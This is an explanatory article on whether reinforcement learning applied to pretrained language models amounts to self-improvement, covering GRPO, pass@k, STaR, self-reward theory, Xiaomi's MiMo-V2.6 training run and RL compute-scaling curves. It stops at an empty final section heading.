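# Does scaling reinforcement learning on a pretrained model amount to self-improvement?

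## How reinforcement learning follows pretraining, and three meanings of self-improvement

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Its best-known successes used to be in games such as Go. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use RL as the last big stage of training. The model repeatedly attempts mathematics problems, programming tasks or office tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts.

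Since the model learns at this stage from text it has written itself, people often call the process self-improvement. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used the word in the title of its October 2026 technical report, *MiMo-V2.6: Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement*. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute what they describe as a widespread belief that such training lets language models improve themselves continuously. But authors use the word in at least three senses, and a training run can be self-improvement in one sense while falling far short of another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens in a run.

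### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. All stages of training change the same weights, but they differ in the text they use and in how they measure improvement.

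In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Xiaomi's larger model went through 30 trillion tokens, some of them encoding images and sound. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge, but by default it continues text, which isn't the same as answering questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to several pretrained models. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the problem was put in a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text contained questions joined to their answers.

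Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different data, to prepare it for RL. Xiaomi used records of models working through tasks with software tools, mixed with code and other text, and increased the amount of text the model can handle at once to a million tokens. Not every developer has a separate mid-training stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also raises the probability of given text, but the text now consists of tasks paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers' format, style and, to some extent, skill. When the answers come from another model, SFT is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another.

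RL doesn't need example answers. The developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the model writes the attempts. Some developers apply RL directly to the pretrained model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero in early 2025, while Xiaomi did a short round of SFT first. This makes the term "base model" ambiguous. Here it means the model as it stands before the RL run, whatever training it has already had. Yue and colleagues used base models with only pretraining for their mathematics experiments. For coding they used models that had already been fine-tuned, because open-source RL straight from pretraining tends to be unstable on coding tasks. Comparisons of "base" and "RL" models in two papers can therefore measure different things.

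### One step of reinforcement learning

Take a single task: a program with a bug, and a set of tests that the repaired program should pass. The training software puts the task to the model 16 times. Each complete attempt, including any use of tools on the way, is a *rollout*, and the 16 rollouts form a group. They differ from one another because the software draws tokens at random. A *verifier*, meaning a program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded, then marks each rollout. Here the verifier is the test suite, and it gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. (Where no program can decide, a developer may use a *grader*, a model that judges the quality of an attempt.)

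Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the *advantage* of each rollout is its reward minus that mean:

- each of the 4 successes gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each of the 12 failures gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The software now changes the weights slightly to make the tokens of the successful rollouts more probable and those of the failed ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The advantages sum to zero, since 4 × 0.75 equals 12 × 0.25. Subtracting the mean reduces noise and lets failures count as evidence too, without biasing the average direction of the update.

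Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task. Li, Wu, Guo and others at the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO normally needs a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which takes less memory. Every token of a rollout gets the same value, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). So if the model makes a mistake but then fixes it and produces a working program, the update makes the mistake more probable along with the rest. Training separates the useful steps from the mistakes only over many rollouts.

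As first published, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that is 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to tasks the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses the plain differences, as in the worked example. It also drops GRPO's division by rollout length. That division penalizes each token of a wrong 10,000-token answer a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer, so the model can drift towards long wrong answers.

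How much does one group move the model? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact answer for pass-or-fail rewards. With k successes among G rollouts, the GRPO update from that task is

σ × (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s₊ is the average change of weights that would make the successful rollouts more probable, and s₋ is the same for the failed ones. The bracket gives the direction of the update. The factor σ, which is just the standard deviation of the rewards, scales its size: 0.5 when 8 of 16 rollouts pass, 0.43 when 4 do, 0.24 when 1 does. (In Dr. GRPO the factor is σ², which falls off faster.)

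When all 16 attempts pass, the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. When all 16 fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is again zero. In both cases the group provides no training signal, so the compute used to generate it is wasted. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, this is 1% when p = 25%, 44% when p = 5%, and 85% when p = 1%. Bay and Yearick used measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and found that with groups of 8, a common size, 44% would be unanimous.

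The open-source training system *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by sampling more tasks than it needs and discarding the unanimous groups, and Xiaomi's software filters its groups of 16 in the same way. This saves training effort but does not produce a signal from the discarded groups. During DAPO's training, the number of tasks that the model always solved kept rising, so a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. According to Liu and colleagues, RL also cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer, because the model receives no reward. This limit applies to each task separately, and practice on easier tasks may still help with harder ones.

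After the update, the software draws the next tasks and samples new rollouts from the updated model, so the training data changes along with the model. The intuition behind "self-improvement" is that a better model writes better attempts, which the next update then uses, whereas the example answers in SFT are the same however good the model is.

### Counting successes: pass@1, pass@k and the token budget

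Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and most headline scores are pass@1 averaged over a benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can be much higher. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 small programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

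Chen and colleagues also gave the standard way to estimate pass@k. Sample n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. For the 16 rollouts with 4 successes and k = 4, there are C(12, 4) = 495 all-failure sets among C(16, 4) = 1,820, so pass@4 comes to 0.73. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68. The formula with binomial coefficients is right on average, while the shortcut comes out too low on average, because errors in the estimated success rate do not cancel once one raises them to a power.

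Training affects the two measures differently. One of the Codex problems had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt, so the model would have had a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If training raised that rate to 0.9, pass@1 would rise sharply, but pass@1,000 would barely change because it was already above 99%. *Sharpening* means turning answers that a model sometimes produces into answers it usually produces. How far it can go depends on *coverage*, which is how much probability the model gives to successful attempts before RL starts.

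Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to measure what a model can solve at all. They note that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and that this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts, so they read samples of the reasoning by hand. Passing a full set of program tests by luck is much less likely. The value of k also has to stay realistic, because with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. Results also depend on the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, was best for pass@100 and a low one was best for pass@1.

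Every such number also depends on a *token budget*, the maximum length of an attempt. An attempt that is cut off before its answer counts as a failure, in both training and testing, even if the reasoning was sound. A model that finishes half its attempts and gets 80% of those right has a pass@1 of 40%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) writes pass@k under a budget as the share of problems with at least one finished attempt, multiplied by the share of those problems with a correct one. The first factor can be small. Yang tested five models that reason at length before answering, and they finished between 12% and 65% of their physics derivations within budgets of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens and no retraining, the same models finished 82% to 93%.

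### Learning from own attempts

In the weakest sense of self-improvement, the model writes the attempts it learns from, and outsiders supply the tasks and the rewards. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early and very plain example, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a pretrained model of 6 billion parameters, and with sets of questions that came with correct answers but no worked solutions. The procedure is a loop:

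1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it write out reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the attempts whose final answer matches the known one.
3. Fine-tune the original model on what is left.
4. Use the new model to write the next batch, and repeat until the score levels off.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J answered 36.6% of questions correctly with worked examples alone and 68.8% after the loop. Fine-tuning the same model to answer without reasoning reached 60.0%. So training on reasoning the model had written itself raised accuracy more than training on the answers alone, even though the loop used only about 70% of the questions.

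STaR is close to the RL step above. Zelikman and colleagues show that keeping the successes and discarding the failures approximates RL with a reward of 1 or 0. STaR doesn't subtract the mean reward, so it learns nothing from failed attempts. It shares the RL step's weakness on hard problems. Once the model stops solving new training questions, it has nothing new to train on and stops improving. To get past this point, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. The score on CommonsenseQA rose to 72.5%, about level with a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On school mathematics the hints hardly helped, with scores of 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them.

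Zelikman and colleagues write that the method "lets a model improve itself by learning from its own generated reasoning". That is accurate for the reasoning, but people supplied the 9,741 training questions, their answers and the first worked examples. The hints that restarted the stalled loop came from the same answer key. The check was also loose. With five choices per question, a random guess is right one time in five, so some of the reasoning kept for training was bad.

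### A self-supplied training signal

A stronger sense of self-improvement requires the model to produce the tasks, the rewards or both. Most of the theory deals with rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define self-improvement as a process in which a model evaluates and refines its own outputs "without external feedback". They ask how this could work, since processing a model's own outputs cannot create information that was not already in the model. They answer that a model can contain knowledge that is hard to reach by sampling. Judging a given answer is often easier than producing a good one, so training can use the model's judgments to improve its answers.

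Let π(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and let r(y | x) be a *self-reward*, a score computed from the base model alone. This score could be the model's own evaluation of the response or the response's probability under the model. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. A fully sharpened model always gives the highest-scoring response. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "sharpening", which also covers RL with an outside verifier.

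The simplest self-reward is log π(y | x). RL with this reward, plus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, has a known solution in which the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.25 the power is 5, and the probabilities become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. If the first response is the correct one, pass@1 rises from 50% to 92% with no outside information. But pass@1 falls from 30% to 7% if the second is correct, because the model now puts more probability on a wrong response. The benefit therefore depends on whether responses with high self-reward are also better. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks by drawing 50 responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest self-reward. This was often more accurate than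 ordinary decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token each time.

Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability that the base model gives to y*, its most likely response to prompt x. If the base model produces y* one time in a hundred on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. RL that deliberately explores unlikely responses can do better under extra assumptions. The prompts come from outside the model, so the theory covers a model that supplies its own rewards but not one that supplies its own tasks.

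The argument about information does not apply when there is an outside verifier. Each test suite result provides the training process with at most one bit of information per rollout, which the model may not have contained before. A limit proved for self-supplied rewards therefore does not necessarily apply to RL with test suites and answer keys.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make the same intuition measurable. A model generates many responses, judges them itself, and then trains on the ones it rated well. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the responses after this filtering minus the accuracy before. Say a model answers 100 times and is right 40 times. If it accepts 32 of the right answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones, the accepted set is 57% right and the gap is 17 points. If it accepts half of each, the gap is zero, and training on the accepted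 set doesn't improve accuracy. For the loop to work, the responses must vary in quality, the model's judgments must carry information about that quality, and the training step must reproduce the filtered set faithfully. The improvement in one round is at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of open models that had only been pretrained. The smallest models mostly had no gap, since their judgments of their own answers to mathematics problems were useless or misleading. With suitable methods of judging, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute. The kind of task mattered as much. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%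 of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering by its own judgment added 17 percentage points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing.

They also ran the loop repeatedly on school mathematics, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. Over those rounds pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models were losing rare correct answers as they became more reliable on common ones. Some of the first-round gain came from formatting rather than sharpening. Two of the models improved by more than the gap allowed because fine-tuning had taught them to put the answer in the format that the scoring program expected. The models are old and their answers were at most 512 tokens long, so the number of rounds may differ in other settings. The reason for the stall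 is more general, since the loop takes in no new information and uses up the gap it needs in order to improve the model.

### Compounding improvement

In the strongest sense, also called *recursive self-improvement*, each better model makes the next round of improvement more productive. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, devoted a blog post to the idea in 2008. In a passage quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he ties recursion to giving an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". GRPO does not do this, because it changes the model's weights but leaves the algorithm, the verifiers and the choice of tasks as the developers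 set them. Recursion in Yudkowsky's sense would need models that do the developers' work, such as writing training code, building tasks and designing experiments.

Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, breaks the idea into three conditions. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models. Each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last. And the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

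Continued improvement alone does not meet these conditions. Suppose every round uses the same amount of resources. Gains of 10, 10 and 10 are steady progress, while gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. Gains compound only when they grow from round to round, as in 10, 12, 14.4. Ordinary benchmark scores make these patterns hard to distinguish because percentages cannot exceed 100, so gains must shrink near the top regardless of what the model is doing. The amount of resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance is a better measure because it has no such ceiling.

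Gains per round can also grow because the developer spent more on computing or hired more people. Showing that the model caused the growth would require comparing how much an older and a newer model each help with the same round of work, with the same budget and staff.

In STaR, a better model solves more of the training questions, which gives it more to learn from and improves it further. This small amount of feedback can easily be mistaken for compounding, but the question set is fixed, so improvement stops when the model can solve no more of the questions.

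### What each meaning predicts

A benchmark score that rises during a single RL run is consistent with all three meanings, but also with the more ordinary hypothesis that more training of almost any kind would have helped. The table lists observations that distinguish these possibilities. "Outside tests" are tests that played no role in training.

| Meaning | What one would expect to observe | What would count against it |
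| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from own attempts | Pass@1 on outside tests rises after training on the model's own rollouts. Learning stalls on tasks where no rollout succeeds, and picks up when people supply suitable new ones. | Rewards given at random produce the same gain, or the gain is confined to the training tasks. |
| Self-supplied training signal | Scores on outside tests rise although the model produced the tasks, the rewards or both. With self-supplied rewards, the gain is largest where the generation-verification gap is wide. | The model's scores for its own work rise while outside tests stay flat, or progress ends when people withdraw their tasks and verifiers. |
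| Compounding improvement | At equal cost, a round of development with the newer model's help gains more than the same round with the older model's help, and this repeats over several rounds. | Gains per round stay level or shrink at equal cost, or their growth traces back to more compute, staff or outside data. |

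## The MiMo-V2.6 run and what its report claims

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* calls RL "the central training paradigm for advancing large foundation models towards self-improvement" in its abstract. The introduction describes recursive self-improvement as a vision of models that "expand their capabilities through sustained exploration and feedback", and presents the paper's own work as a practical step in large-scale RL. The conclusion goes further and calls the work a practical step toward self-improvement, but the paper never claims to have achieved it.

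Xiaomi's definition is much looser than Good's or Yudkowsky's. It requires exploration, feedback and growing capability, but not that a better model make the next round more productive. Any RL run that works and lasts long enough would qualify. STaR would probably qualify too, at least until it ran out of questions it could solve. So although Xiaomi uses the word "recursive", its definition is closer to learning from a model's own attempts than to compounding improvement.

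Some press coverage was bolder. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), a Chinese news article about the release, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that the model learns by trial and error, without people feeding it. Xiaomi's own account doesn't support this, because its staff decided on the tasks, tests and grading rules, even if models did much of the building.

### Two models, 30 steps

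Xiaomi trained two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 1.02 trillion parameters and MiMo-V2.6-Flash with 310 billion. Both are *mixture-of-experts* models. Most of their layers contain hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Only 42 billion of Pro's parameters and 15 billion of Flash's are therefore used for each token, which reduces the compute needed to generate the large amounts of text that RL requires.

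Before RL began, the base models had gone through pretraining, mid-training and a short round of SFT. They could already work as *agents*, pursuing a task over many turns by running commands, reading files and reacting to the results.

Each step of the run used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or 25,088 rollouts. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, these totaled 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so an average rollout was about as long as a novel. Thirty steps come to about 750,000 rollouts and 80 to 110 billion tokens per model, which is less than half a percent of the 30 trillion tokens in Pro's pretraining.

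Xiaomi puts the cost at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, 43.8% went on generating rollouts, 43.5% on updating the weights and 12.7% on grading. More than half of Pro's cost therefore went on producing and grading training data that did not exist before the run. Franzen (2026) notes in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the training reinforced entire agent workflows and not just short answers, which explains why the rollouts cost so much.

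These figures leave out the earlier training stages, building the tasks, staff and earlier experiments. Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo team, said the team had spent nearly six months studying how far RL could scale, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). The $2.6 million therefore covers running the recipe once and excludes the cost of developing it.

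In one of those experiments, Xiaomi compared two RL runs of Pro that differed only in whether training could change the router's weights. When it could, the load became increasingly uneven across experts. Within 20 steps, in the layer Xiaomi examined, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of experts that were almost unused rose from 0.5% to 22%. The engineers then put the original router back into the step-20 model. The load evened out and the benchmark scores stayed the same, so the experts were undamaged. Xiaomi froze the router for the main run.

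The main run also needed people to keep it going. Memory errors, a cluster failure and an unreachable grader interrupted it, and Xiaomi's engineers changed how they split the work between processors after some processors ran out of memory. This is the kind of friction Lambert has in mind.

### The three things Xiaomi scaled

Xiaomi describes the run as scaling RL along three dimensions, the first of which is the amount of computation in each step. Large batches are hard to organize because agent tasks vary widely in duration. The average rollout time varied by a factor of 66 across the 25 task sources in *MiMo-V2.6*. If the software waited for the slowest rollout before every update, most of the processors would sit idle.

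Xiaomi therefore trains asynchronously, with generation, grading and training running at the same time. Once enough groups of rollouts have finished, the software interrupts the unfinished ones, updates the weights and lets the new version of the model continue them. As a result, different parts of one rollout can come from different versions of the model.

This complicates the update described earlier, which assumes that the current model wrote the attempts. Xiaomi corrects for the difference with an importance ratio for each token:

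r = (probability of the token under the current model) / (probability when the model wrote it).

The update multiplies the token's advantage by r, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the advantage is multiplied by 1.5. If r falls outside a permitted range, initially 0.2 to 5, the software ignores the token, because the old text is no longer very informative about the current model. During the run, Xiaomi widened or narrowed this range to keep the model's choices from becoming too predictable or too random.

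The second dimension is the variety of *environments*, meaning the files, programs and checks that surround a task. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following instructions in a long context 3%. Every batch mixed these. Developers often train separate models for separate fields, and Xiaomi's slogan for training one model on all of them is "You Only RL Once". The software around the model also varied.

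The third is the computation spent on grading. A test suite gives every passing program the same reward, even if the code is clumsy. For most coding tasks, Xiaomi had a grader inspect all 16 attempts together and shift credit from the worse passing solutions to the better ones.

Xiaomi scaled all three together. The final curves therefore show what the whole package achieved but can't reveal how much each part contributed.

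### Scores during the run

The main benchmark is DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long software engineering tasks. Xiaomi reports an "average@3" score, which is the average success rate over three attempts at each task. It therefore estimates pass@1, not pass@3.

| | Pro | Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE score before RL | 58.4% | 48.7% |
| DeepSWE score after RL | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Gain in percentage points | 14.2 | 17.0 |
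| Share of failures removed | 34% | 33% |
| Approximate cost per rollout | $3.50 | $1.10 |

Flash gained more points than Pro, but it also had more room to improve. Each run removed about a third of its model's failures. Flash finished 7 points above Pro's starting score, so less than a million dollars of RL more than made up for the difference in size on this benchmark.

Scores also rose on AutomationBench, where agents carry out office workflows across several applications, and on Xiaomi's own visual coding benchmark. All the curves fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Xiaomi's in-house tests are weaker evidence than the public ones because Xiaomi also designed the training tasks.

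According to 新智元, the average pass rate on the training tasks rose by 25% for Flash and 12% for Pro, relative to its starting value. On DeepSWE, which was not part of training, the relative gains were 35% and 24%. If the models had mostly memorized their training tasks, one would expect larger gains on those tasks than on DeepSWE. The comparison is rough, since the training tasks cover more fields and may differ in difficulty.

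Xiaomi acknowledges in *MiMo-V2.6* that token use rose along with the scores, although the abstract also credits the grader with steering the model towards shorter solutions. In a smaller experiment with Flash on coding tasks alone, the length of attempts grew rapidly without the grader and only gradually with it, so "shorter" means shorter than without grading. But a model may score higher simply because it works longer on each task, and a curve of scores over training steps doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that.

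Xiaomi reports slightly different scores in its comparison with other companies' models, 71.9% for Pro and 67.9% for Flash. After RL, Xiaomi trained both models further using several specialized teacher models, so the scores from before that training are the right ones for judging what RL did.

### Harnesses the model had not practiced in

A *harness* is the program that connects a model to its tools. It contains the standing instructions, sets which tools the model can call and in what format, runs the calls, and drops or summarizes old material when the conversation gets too long. The same weights can score very differently in different harnesses. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that Xiaomi used in a separate distillation experiment, solved between 36% and 61% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, depending on the harness.

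A model's score can therefore rise just because it has learned the quirks of one harness, such as how to format an edit so that the editing tool accepts it, without getting better at repairing programs. If that happened, most of the gain should disappear in a harness with different tools and instructions.

To test this, Xiaomi trained a model in four minimal harnesses and measured its DeepSWE score in three others that it had kept out of the training: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source mini-swe-agent. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the score rose in all three, and that their average pass@1 went from about 50% to 66%. The gap between the training harnesses and the held-out ones narrowed during training.

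A gain of 16 points without any RL practice in those harnesses is hard to explain by quirks. It is probably the best evidence in Xiaomi's report that the model learned something that carries over to other settings. But the gain comes from a dedicated experiment on a model Xiaomi doesn't name, so it may not describe either of the main runs. Xiaomi also doesn't state whether the mid-training data included work done in the three harnesses it kept out of RL. Such data could have raised the starting score, but would not by itself explain why the score kept rising during RL. All seven harnesses ran the same benchmark, so the experiment tests transfer between harnesses but provides little evidence about transfer to other kinds of work.

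### The livestream, the weights and the outside score

On September 17, 2026, while both runs were still going, Luo published a link to a live dashboard. TechNode reported that the dashboard took its numbers directly from the training logs and showed rewards, rollout counts, the duration of each step and the running cost.

Developers usually publish only finished runs, so outsiders don't know how many failed. A livestream makes failures harder to hide, but only after it starts. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news article from the same day, puts Pro at step 12 and Flash at step 17. Xiaomi therefore already knew how the first part of each run had gone when it invited the public to watch the rest.

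The snapshot in that article shows that Pro had cost $806,349 after 12 steps, or about $67,000 per step. The final cost was $2.62 million, so the other 18 steps must have averaged about $101,000 each. Flash's average rose from about $21,000 to $38,000 per step. Longer rollouts probably explain the increases, since token counts were growing, but the interruptions may also have raised the cost. Plotting scores against steps therefore makes late progress look cheaper than it was, and Xiaomi sensibly plots the DeepSWE scores against cost.

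Both runs finished in under six days, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026), and Xiaomi released the weights on September 21 under a license that allows anyone to download, use and modify them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, initially contained the post-RL versions of Pro and Flash and a small distilled model. It did not contain the pre-RL versions, so outsiders could not compare each model before and after RL, which is the comparison that matters most here.

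In *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives the finished model a score of 46 on an index that combines ten evaluations, which ranks it first among 114 large models with downloadable weights. The best closed models scored 53 at the time. Pro's predecessor had scored 26 on a slightly different version of the index, according to the firm's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

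In further results from October, Pro scored 45% on FrontierCode 1.1, the highest of the open models. The benchmark tests whether a change to a real code repository is good enough for its maintainers to accept. 快科技 reported in *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026) that Xiaomi publicized this and other outside evaluations.

These scores make it unlikely that Xiaomi merely tuned the model to its own tests. But they measure the finished model, so they don't separate the effect of RL from that of everything else that went into it.

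Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of "illegal distillation", meaning training on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude without permission, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). If this is true, some of the released model's ability came from a stronger model made by another company. The rise during RL would still be real, because Xiaomi measured it from the base model's own score, but training on Claude's outputs could have helped make it possible.

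### Missing measurements

Xiaomi's report contains two controlled comparisons of how to run RL, one with and without the grader and one with and without a frozen router. They help other developers to keep such a run stable. To find out where the gain came from, one would need other measurements, and the report has none of the following five:

- **Pass@k for the base model.** Xiaomi reports only the average success rate of single attempts. Suppose Pro, before RL, always solved the same 58.4% of the DeepSWE tasks and always failed the rest. Its pass@3 would then also be 58.4%, and the rise to 72.6% would have to include tasks that were previously out of reach. Now suppose that it solved every task 58.4% of the time. Its pass@3 would be 1 − 0.416³, or 93%, and sharpening alone could explain the whole gain. The truth must lie somewhere in between. Xiaomi made three attempts at each task anyway,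 so it could calculate pass@3 from results it already has, though a serious test would need a larger k.
- **A run without mid-training.** Xiaomi writes that mid-training expands the exploration space, and that this lets the model discover better ways of solving tasks during RL. That may well be right, but only a second run from a model without this stage could show how much of the later gain depends on it.
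- **Another use of the same money.** Would $2.6 million of SFT on good examples, or of distillation from a stronger model, have raised the scores as much? Xiaomi's results can't rule that out.
- **A repeat of the same run.** Each model went through the published run once. That Pro and Flash improved by similar amounts is some reassurance, since they differ in size and had the same recipe. The Pro run with the trainable router might have served as a partial repeat, but Xiaomi published its expert loads and not its learning curve.
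- **A second round.** Xiaomi did not start another RL run from the improved model, so there is no second gain to compare with the first.

Xiaomi's measurements support the weakest of the three meanings of self-improvement, learning from one's own attempts. The models trained on their own rollouts and then solved more tasks from outside the training set. The dedicated experiment shows that such a gain can persist when the harness changes. The weakest meaning doesn't require a comparison with other training, but without one we can't tell whether learning from their own attempts was a better way for the models to improve.

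Some of the training signal also comes from the model itself. For example, a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before RL grades some of the office tasks. But this grader stays the same while the model in training improves, and Xiaomi did not measure how much of the gain came from its grades. Xiaomi also did not try a run without the tests and answer keys that people supplied.

The run provides no evidence for or against compounding improvement, because Xiaomi did not compare how much the old and new models would each help with a further round. Each of the 30 steps did begin with a slightly better model than the step before, but that is only the limited feedback already present in STaR.

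## How performance rises with RL compute

Xiaomi's run lasted 30 steps, too few to show how its curve would continue. To find out how such curves behave over longer runs, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) Most runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had been through SFT on worked reasoning. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, and using more compute meant repeating the same set of about 53,000 problems more times. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 steps. The score was the share of correct attempts.

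### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the rise in this score with the formula

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B), where

- C is the compute spent on RL so far, in GPU-hours
- R_C is the pass rate after that much compute
- R_0 is the pass rate at the start
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain
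- B sets how steep the rise is.

If R_0 = 0.20, A = 0.60 and B = 1, the right-hand side at C_mid is 0.40/2 = 0.20, and adding R_0 gives a score of 0.40. At ten times C_mid, the right-hand side is 0.40/1.1 and the score is about 0.564. At a hundred times C_mid, the score is about 0.596. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint therefore adds about 16 points, and the second adds about 3. With a larger B, the same rise happens over a narrower range of compute. If B were 2, the model would already reach about 0.596 at ten times C_mid.

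The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, when scores rise quickly and less regularly. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely. Fitting the whole run gives a ceiling of 0.655.

The choice of formula mattered because a power law, the usual choice in studies of pretraining, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same data, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. But the successful prediction also covered a rather flat part of the curve. The published values for this run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the compute produced about 5% of the gain.

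The method also works only for runs that stay stable. A recipe modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which no curve fitted to the early part of the run would have predicted. The instability came as more of the model's attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

### What moves the ceiling

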